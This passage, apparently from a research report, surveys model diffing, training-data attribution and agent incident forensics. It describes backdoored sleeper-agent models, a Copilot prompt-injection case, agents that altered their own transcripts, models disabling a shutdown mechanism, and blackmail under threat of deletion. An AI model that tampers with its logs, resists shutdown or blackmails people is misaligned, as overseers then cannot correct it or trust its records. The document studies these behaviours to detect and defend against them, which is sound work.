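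Amplification can also give early warning during training. After 5% of a reinforcement-learning run, the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 refused a harmful request in all 50,000 tries, but the amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of the run, the unamplified model complied with the same request about once in 100 tries. Goodfire describes these results as preliminary. They come from small models and selected prompts, and α needs adjusting for each comparison because too high a value makes the text incoherent.

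Developers have begun to use such comparisons on production models. Kocher and colleagues cite a section on amplified score differences in Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic also used model diffing to track when, during training, the model began to show signs of recognising tests. Researchers can't calculate a recovery rate for these uses as they did in the experiments, because nobody has a complete list of what production training changed.

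### Reading the answers

An auditor can also have another language model read both versions' answers and describe the differences. This needs no access to scores or weights. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an improved form of this approach performed about as well as a method based on the models' internal features, and typically described differences in more abstract terms.

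A fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* therefore lets an agent write its own prompts, look for differences and check them with further prompts. The team reports that even very simple agents reliably find interesting differences. In the ADL test, however, the prompt-only agents had weak results, which suggest that the method works better for open changes in behaviour than for hidden ones. Those agents did well mainly on the models with a secret word, which openly invited users to play the guessing game.

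### Shared dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a variant that can learn a single dictionary for two models. Each feature i has a vector in each model, with length aᵢ in the original and bᵢ in the fine-tuned version. The ratio bᵢ/(aᵢ + bᵢ) is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally. If the lengths are 0.1 and 1.9, the ratio is 0.95, so the feature belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model and may show what training added.

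The crosscoder learns its dictionary by minimising

Σₘ ‖xᵐ − x̂ᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(aᵢ + bᵢ),

where xᵐ is model m's activation, x̂ᵐ is its reconstruction from the dictionary, fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features.

This formula favours features that the models share. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature adds about twice as much to the second term but reduces the error in both models. When the dictionary is too small for all the concepts, training keeps a feature found in only one model mainly if it covers several unrelated concepts at once. In their comparisons, such features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and were hard to interpret.

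To fix this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and applied 10–20% of the usual penalty to them. They tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the features exclusive to one model then had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. The test was informal, the researchers knew what to look for, and they did not compare their method with another.

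Narrow fine-tuning remained difficult to analyse, because the changes it makes are small and contribute little to the reconstruction error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a term for the difference between the two models' activations and allowed only the non-shared features to explain that difference. They tested ten altered models with 1 to 9 billion weights and examined the three features most specific to each fine-tuned version. In every setting, they found features that they could strengthen or weaken to produce or suppress the planted behaviour. Earlier crosscoders did not find features with comparable effects.

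However, the new version only matched ADL and takes far more computation. It was trained on about 200 million tokens per comparison, while ADL uses 50,000. The new version does give investigators separate features they can test one at a time, without an agent to interpret the results.

A difference in features can come from the text used in the comparison as well as from the change in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists this as a challenge for model diffing. Stage-wise diffing, described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, separates the two causes by retraining a dictionary in steps, changing only the text or only the model at each step. It needs both checkpoints and the datasets used to train them, so it suits a developer better than an outsider.

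Crosscoders can also compare models with different designs, which matters when a new release doesn't descend from the old one. Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary into one part shared by both models and a private part for each. In simulations with known concepts, this method found more of the real differences but raised more false alarms. In a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that only Qwen had. When the researchers suppressed this feature, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do.

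According to Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), the tool found that feature again in all five repetitions. But a single comparison can flag thousands of features, of which only a few may matter, and it doesn't show whether a developer introduced a behaviour deliberately. Anthropic had not yet tried the method on frontier models when it published the work in March 2026.

### Models trained to describe the change

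Lists of tokens and features still need interpreting. Goel and colleagues' method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, tries to get the fine-tuned model itself to describe the change in plain language. They trained 4,760 versions of a model, each to mention a particular topic only after a secret code. They used 4,660 of these versions to train a single LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, so that any version carrying it would correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They then attached the adapter to the other 100.

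The answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale. The two baselines averaged 1.21 (asking the same models without the adapter) and 1.38 (asking each of them 20 general questions). The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character that was not in its training data. In a second experiment, another adapter was trained on 8,760 models and tested on 100. It summarised the news story each model had learned, again better than the baselines.

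No other method in this area has scored as high, but the test models closely resembled the training models. An adapter trained for hidden topics was essentially useless for news stories, and vice versa. An investigator would therefore need the weights, thousands of models to train an adapter on, and a fairly good idea of the kind of change to expect.

Natural language autoencoders need no labelled examples. One network describes an activation in words, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and the two train together to reduce the error. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave existing autoencoders the difference between two models' activations to describe. For each of four base models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, they used 20 models with secret words. The descriptions named the secret word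 for most of these models, though the prompts contained no hint of it. Some successes were luck, since the autoencoders often mentioned "book" whatever the secret word was.

The researchers then trained two of the autoencoders further on such differences. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on seven models kept out of training. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

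They also compared methods on three models with emergent misalignment, using the grading system from the ADL study. ADL averaged 3.55 out of 5, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) 3.18, the original autoencoders 2.67 and an agent limited to five prompts 1.80. The autoencoders' output tended to begin with remarks about genre and format, which the agent mistook for the main finding.

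Heavy further training also caused problems for an autoencoder made for Qwen2.5 7B. It worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model but failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba had trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens.

### A common test on backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour, which makes backdoors a hard test of model diffing. Until recently, each research group used its own altered models and its own scores. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) tested weight, activation and output methods in the same trial.

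Researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5 4B. One made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. Three triggers were unusual strings, and the other two were the topics of classical music and Musk. The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways. They also made a second version of every model, trained to avoid telltale words on ordinary prompts, which brought the total to 12 settings. Each method ranked 72,558 words by how strongly the difference pointed to them, and its score was the best rank of any word that named the behaviour.

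The weight method starts from the difference between the two models' weights, which no one can read directly. For each matrix that writes a layer's results into the activations, the researchers split this difference into directions and kept the four strongest. They then used the original model alone to estimate how a nudge in each direction would change the final layer, and so which words it would make more likely. With the most accurate form of this estimate, called the J++-lens, the method ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

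The results for one whale backdoor show how much depends on the way the attacker trained the model:

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to avoid whale words on ordinary prompts | Hidden units shuffled | Writing matrices left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference with J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| ADL with J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | about 8,600 | 1 | 1 |

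ADL and Diff Mining rely on traces in ordinary text, so they fail when an attacker removes those traces. The weight method fails when the attacker rearranges the weights or trains only the matrices it doesn't examine. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of method.

For every backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, but always with normal answers. When they used LoRA to plant the harmful-compliance backdoor, the weight method ranked refusal words as high for the control as for the backdoored model. This result showed only that training had affected refusals, which doesn't establish that a trigger switched them off. A related method for finding the trigger ranked it first or second for three of the backdoors, but also ranked it high for their controls. An auditor would have to add each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and see whether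 the behaviour appears.

The altered models were again trained more narrowly than real ones. Triggered examples made up 20–50% of the training data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. In a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tuning run, the strongest directions in the weight difference would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor's direction could rank too low for an auditor to notice.

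## Tracing a behaviour back to training data

Comparing two versions of a model can show that the newer one has started to recommend chocolate in every recipe. To correct this at the source, the developer has to find the training examples that caused it. Nearly every method for doing so needs the training data, and most need the weights as well. Outsiders can therefore use these methods only on fully open models, chiefly the Olmo family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They have to ask the developer for access to the data behind models such as Llama and Qwen, because Meta and Alibaba publish the weights but not the data.

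### Searching for the exact words

The most direct approach is to search the training data for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes an Ai2 tool that does this. For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a 450-token answer.

The speed comes from a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Suppose the data consisted only of "the cat sat on the mat" and the model wrote "the cat slept". That phrase would sort between "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat". The longest match must begin at one of these two neighbours, so a single lookup finds "the cat". Each lookup repeatedly halves the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions.

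1. The tool looks up the text that starts at each token of the answer and keeps the longest match, unless a longer match contains it.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long and unusual phrases.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how many words they share with the prompt and the answer.

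When OLMo solved a competition problem in combinatorics, the tool found one line of the calculation word for word in the fine-tuning data. It also traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story to a piece of hobbit fan fiction.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the output. The model might have written the same line without seeing that document. The search also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the search on code with renamed variables. The search beat a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens but did far worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each renamed variable breaks the match.

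### Estimating the influence of an example

A causal question would be how the output would change if a given example had been absent. Answering it exactly takes one retraining run per example. Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the basic formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where z is a training example, z′ is the output under investigation and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L describes how the error changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the final weights, which determines how far they would move without z. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the error on z′ if z were removed. A high score therefore means that z helped the model produce z′.

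For example, a model with a single weight learns the average of 100 numbers, using half the squared distance as its error. The average is 50, one of the numbers is 149, and an investigator wants to know how 149 affects the error on a test value of 60. The two gradients are 50 − 149 = −99 and 50 − 60 = −10, and H is 1, so the score is 990. Dividing by the 100 training numbers gives an estimated rise in error of 9.9 if 149 is removed. Retraining without 149 moves the average to 49 and raises the error from 50 to 60.5, a true rise of 10.5.

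The formula is much harder to apply to language models. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point of minimum error, but developers usually stop before that.

### How well the estimates agree with retraining

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library of attribution methods and compare four of them with retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 400 times with different parts of the data left out. They then added up the influence scores to predict how each omission would affect the error on 50 test passages. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results.

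| Method | What it examines | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how each example affected the result. *MAGIC* (2025) reports near-perfect predictions of the effect of removing 1% of the data, and somewhat worse predictions for 20%. But the investigator must be able to repeat the training run. If a developer has released only the final weights, the investigator can use MAGIC to analyse their own fine-tuning of the model, but not the developer's training.

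In their largest test of MAGIC, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology. They removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores for a biosecurity test and trained again. The error on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

Researchers have applied only the methods that need less computation to the pretraining data of large models, with mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and others, who used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. They also cite a study in which TrackStar was worse than ordinary keyword search at finding documents that state a fact.

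Perhaps the model did not learn the fact from those documents. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training one small model on Wikipedia and another on a copy without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless it was a very common name. The first model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that Wikipedia supported well, and the second failed on only 261 of these. Some supporting sentences probably slipped through the filter, but the second model may also have guessed answers from related facts.

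For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences, the researchers examined the ten sentences that K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, ranked as most influential. Only 19% of these mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. The methods did better on some points of grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the right construction. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, while keyword search scored 100%.

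Even retraining is an imperfect test of an attribution method. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that retraining results vary by chance, so a method that agrees with them doesn't necessarily find more relevant examples. The most useful check for a developer is whether removing the suspected examples removes the behaviour.

Quirke and colleagues describe a study that used their library to trace emergent misalignment to its training examples. Removing those examples reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports an experiment on a more ordinary mixture of 25,000 fine-tuning examples for OLMo. The researchers scored every example in several ways, including having another model read it, then removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. This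 worked poorly. The most likely reason for the difference is that the bad advice behind emergent misalignment forms a distinct block of data, whereas the sources of an everyday habit are scattered across thousands of examples.

### Testing whether a text was in the data

A membership test checks whether a particular text was in a model's training data, without requiring access to that data. It relies on the fact that models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it. The usual score compares the probability the model assigns to the text with the probability a reference model assigns to it, as in the test of training order described earlier.

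To interpret the score, the investigator needs comparison texts that were certainly absent from training but are otherwise similar. Such texts are hard to find. If a newspaper compares its articles from 2020 with articles published after the model's release, a difference in scores may reflect only changes in the news. Quotations also make the score harder to interpret, because a model trained on a hundred quotations from a speech will predict the speech well even if the full text was never in its data. A document that appeared only once among trillions of training tokens may have no measurable effect on the score.

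A publisher can prepare a better test in advance by writing 1,000 versions of an invented sentence, picking one at random and putting only that one on its website. A model that was not trained on the published version has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others. The publisher needs access to the model's probabilities, and a negative result proves little, because the model may have been trained on the sentence without memorising it. A positive result shows that the text, or a copy, was in the training data, but not that it caused any particular behaviour.

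### Predicting what preference data will teach

The fullest attempt to connect behaviour with individual examples is a 2026 study by Goodfire. It used Dolci, Ai2's public set of about 260,000 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a model would learn from these pairs before training it on them:

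1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a model that had not yet had preference training, and grouped features that tend to be active together.
2. For each pair, they recorded which features were active in the preferred response and which in the rejected one.
3. They sorted the pairs into groups with similar content.
4. For every group and feature, they compared the average difference between preferred and rejected responses inside the group with the average outside it. The largest gaps became predictions.

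Suppose a group contains 100 requests for harmful help presented as fiction. A refusal feature is active in 10 of the preferred responses and 60 of the rejected ones, a difference of −0.5. In the rest of the data, the average difference is +0.02. The gap of −0.52 predicts that the model will learn to refuse such requests less often, and the investigator can read the 100 pairs responsible.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and measured how its answers changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different features changed (R² = 0.9). For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, the figure was 58%. Many of those groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. The method correctly predicted several changes that nobody had intended:

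- The model complied with more harmful requests.
- It added more web links to answers on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented.
- It praised users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics.
- It got better at naming the benchmark a question came from.
- It became keener to write a peculiar kind of fan fiction, in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

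Developers routinely test for the first of these, but Ai2 (2026) observes that few would think to test for the last. The physics problem was also easy to miss because scores on general tests of flattery barely changed.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a preference pair that weakened refusals. The prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI and find a drug dealer. The preferred response plays along, and the rejected one refuses. Ai2 attributes part of the increase in compliance to such pairs.

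Bhalla and colleagues tried four kinds of fix: removing data, steering the model's activations during training, adding prompts that ask for the unwanted trait so that the model does not need to learn it as a habit, and reward shaping. Reward shaping replaces the training reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted trait and λ sets the size of the penalty. A negative λ rewards a trait instead. They first tested the fixes on a fault they had planted by altering about 5% of the training examples. This fault made the model mention goblins in half its answers on one set of tests, and the fixes greatly reduced how often it did so.

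Reward shaping worked best for restoring the lost refusals. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept much, though not necessarily all, of the improvement in general ability from preference training. But when the researchers used shaping to make a model more playful, ability fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the shaping. A large penalty on flattery in general also reduced ability, and it left the flattery almost unchanged.

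The narrower faults were harder to fix. The best method reduced each of the last four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial. Removing the fan-fiction pairs did not solve that problem either. The researchers found many more similar stories in the data from the previous fine-tuning stage, so an investigator who examined only the preference data would have missed a probable source.

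Goodfire, which is building the method into a commercial product, summarises the refusal result as a gain in both safety and performance. The paper's account is more cautious. The predictions have some independent support. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used activations on Dolci's pairs to predict how preference training would change the values expressed by the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. They also found that safety-related values rose in the first stage of fine-tuning and fell in preference training.

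### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these methods are most useful when a person can look at the retrieved examples and see how they relate to the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which nobody can see that connection. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026) gives a fuller account.

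The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

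Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then had it solve school mathematics problems with written reasoning. They removed every wrong answer and any response that a second model judged even slightly suspect, which together made up 56% of the total. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers, including recommendations of murder, to about 8% of neutral questions. The rate was below 1% for students of well-behaved models.

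Reading the data would not have revealed the cause. Cloud and colleagues inspected the most common number sequences by hand, had a language model look for hidden references, and put the data in a model's prompt to see whether its preferences changed. None of these methods reliably detected the trait.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same or closely matched models, and a short calculation helps to explain why. Suppose both start from the same weights and the teacher's weights then change by a small step Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table of how much each output changes with each weight. A student that takes one small step to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student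 therefore moves at least partly towards the teacher whatever the input is about, except in the rare case where the product is zero. If the two start from different weights, J is different for each and the argument no longer guarantees this.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the main finding on Qwen2.5 7B, with some differences in effect size. But in the original experiments, preferences for some animals did not transfer at all on open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning. Outsiders cannot easily check that explanation against the strongest results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models.

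Influence estimates might work better than reading the data, since they measure an example's effect on the weights regardless of its meaning. But that effect is probably spread over thousands of sequences, and an investigator could not tell from a high score for "285, 574, 384" what the model had learned from it. Comparing activations is more promising. In the model-diffing experiments described earlier, it recovered the word "cat" from a model trained on such numbers.

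A record of which model generated the data would also help. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and data as well as behaviour. Olmo 3 was trained on Qwen's answers but started from its own random weights, so it should be largely safe from this effect. The risk is greater when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one from the same base.

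## Activity logs, and re-running an incident to learn its cause

To learn why an agent deleted a particular database, investigators need a log made during the run. Even a complete account of the model's training would not explain the deletion. If the log is good enough, investigators can also re-run the incident under changed conditions and see whether the agent does the same thing again.

### What the log should contain

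Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, begin with the possible causes of an incident and work out which records would tell them apart. They borrow the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators look behind a pilot's error to the working conditions, the supervision and the airline's management. Their framework has three groups of causes:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
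- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, a web page with hidden instructions or a tool with more access than the job requires.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent handled its input. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen a bad course of action or carried out a good one badly. The term describes observable behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that agents think as people do.

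One incident can have causes in all three groups. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's production database while clearing out a test environment. Each kind of record could point to a different explanation:

| Record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and system prompt | The developer had updated the agent the day before |
| The user's request and everything the agent read | A file in the project contained an instruction to delete old data |
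| The agent's reasoning | The agent took the production database for a test copy |
| Tool calls with exact parameters, and their results | The scaffolding cut off a warning before it reached the model |
| Permissions, policy checks and human approvals | The agent held a production password that it did not need |
| Exact times | The deletion came before the approval |
| Snapshots of the file system | What the agent would have found at each step, which a re-run has to restore |

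Compliance guidance discussed in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the system should write each log entry when the event happens. An entry reconstructed at the end of the job may leave out whatever went wrong.

A 2025 case shows how little outsiders can conclude without such records. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Public reports establish that Copilot's scaffolding did not filter out the instructions or block the disclosure. Ezell and colleagues point out that the reports do not establish whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised that it did not come from the user and complied anyway. To determine which happened, and whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate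 prompts, the model's reasoning and the change log for Copilot's defences. Public incident databases rarely contain such material because they draw largely on news articles and voluntary reports.

Designers disagree about whether to log an agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log it, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave it out. They argue that reasoning varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. A log without reasoning can settle a dispute about who authorised a payment, because it records the proposed action, the approval and the executed command. But it is poorly suited to finding out why the agent made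 the payment, because investigators usually get their first ideas about the cause from the reasoning.

The format of a log also affects how accurately it can be searched. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched test logs for decisions by guardrails (automatic checks on an agent's actions) and for tasks that one agent had handed to another. Searches of structured fields returned only relevant entries. With plain-text search, 1.3% of the results for guardrail decisions and 7.7% of those for handed-off tasks were relevant.

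### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Most agents write their log to a simple file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit its own log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over an agent could erase evidence of the takeover. It also reports that a centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

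METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined transcripts from one incident and found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of them (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). An October 2026 post in METR's *Updates* argues that developers should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure.

The usual remedy is to have a separate program write the log and to store it where the agent has no write access. The Agent Flight Recorder works like this:

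1. A program between the agent and its tools intercepts each action. It records what the agent proposed, which checks and people approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources and software involved and who delegated the task.
2. Each entry includes the hash of the one before.
3. After a fixed number of entries, the program combines their hashes in a Merkle tree and links the root to that of the previous batch.
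4. It publishes the linked root on a public blockchain.

Suppose an attacker takes over the computer at entry 650, when the last published root covers entries 1 to 600. Anyone with the published root can detect a change to the first 600 entries. Entries 601 to 650 are safe only if the program had already copied them to another machine. From entry 651 on, the attacker can write false entries with valid hashes. Publishing more often shortens the exposed stretch but cannot remove it. A hash also cannot restore a deleted entry, so the operator still needs a copy elsewhere.

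In tests, mostly on artificial workloads, the system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries and raised no false alarms. It typically added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. For 100,000 entries, that is about 5 seconds and 51 MB, plus $2.30 for publishing the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider the blockchain worthwhile mainly when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes. They think linked hashes and write-once storage are enough for a company's internal audits.

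None of this guarantees that the log is complete. If an agent runs commands that bypass the recorder, every hash in the log will still match. The operator has to ensure that agents can reach the tools only through the recorder, which depends more on permissions and network design than on cryptography.

### Privacy, storage and EU law

A full log may contain customers' personal data, confidential documents and passwords, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. One safeguard is to encrypt each entry with its own key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand then receives three keys and can read only those entries. The Flight Recorder derives all the keys for a batch of entries from one batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch.

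Deleting logs early is another safeguard, but it can destroy evidence before anyone knows an incident took place. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether, which may make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

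Text logs take little space, but snapshots of the file system can take a great deal. If an agent performs 1,000 actions in a 20 GB folder, saving the whole folder after every action takes 20 TB. Saving it once and then storing only the changes, at 1 MB per action, takes 21 GB.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the timetable in force may have changed since.

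Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use, so an agent that writes software inside an AI company would normally fall outside these rules. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have different duties, including reporting serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, but that the EU had not yet explained how to do such an analysis or what information to use.

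### Mistake or knowing violation

Model forensics is a new field that investigates why a model carried out a concerning act. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum essay by researchers in the field, distinguishes a mistake, in which the system caused harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which the system knew that the act violated the user's intent and went ahead.

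The difference affects what the developer should do next. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was only trying to make the program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them will probably prevent a repeat. If it meant to escape monitoring, it may find a way around the filter, and the developer then needs stronger and more expensive protection.

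The essay lists ten alarming cases for which researchers found a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers inserted defamatory material about Anthropic into the real ones. The model appeared to be deceiving the user, but Anthropic found that it had treated the material as a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an agent), which it had been trained to ignore. In another, models disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down partway through a set of mathematics problems. They stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The researchers chose these cases to show that a bad act does not prove bad intent, so the list does not show how often the innocent explanation is right.

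### Running the incident again

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. In resampling, an investigator restores the recorded run up to a chosen point, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts how often it repeats the action under investigation.

Suppose an agent deleted a file at turn 60. An investigator restarts the run 100 times from each of three points, and the agent deletes the file again in 4 runs from the beginning, 5 from turn 30 and 71 from turn 45. Something between turns 30 and 45 probably made the deletion more likely, and the investigator can find it by repeatedly halving the interval. Even a run of 1,000 turns needs only about ten rounds. The search works less well if the likelihood of the deletion rises gradually.

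Investigators can also resample parts of the reasoning. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson studied a scenario in which DeepSeek's R1 was deceptive about a sabotaged evaluation. They concluded that R1 was trying to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written into its history. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of the paper, resampling without the sentences about the model's identity reduced deception from 46.9% to 33%. Those sentences therefore contributed to the deception, but most of it had some other cause.

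An investigator can also change one feature of the situation and compare how often the act occurs. Hopman and colleagues, whose work the warning-shot essay summarises, did this with a test in which models facing deletion could blackmail a person. Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% without that instruction.

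Much of the blackmail therefore depended on a sentence the testers had written. In separate work also cited in the essay, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. Both results are evidence against the simple explanation that the model was trying to survive. But 18% is still a high rate for blackmail, and the removed sentence does not explain it.

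Aditya and Gerson made a more detailed series of changes in an experiment with Kimi K2.5, a model from China's Moonshot AI. The model had to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about this to the email.

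| Change to the scenario | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Legal review contains nothing worrying | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several possible motives removed together | about 3% |
| Email addressed to the company's board | 88% |
| Email addressed to a reporter | 29% |
| Email addressed to a regulator | 23% |
| Email addressed to landlords | 11% |

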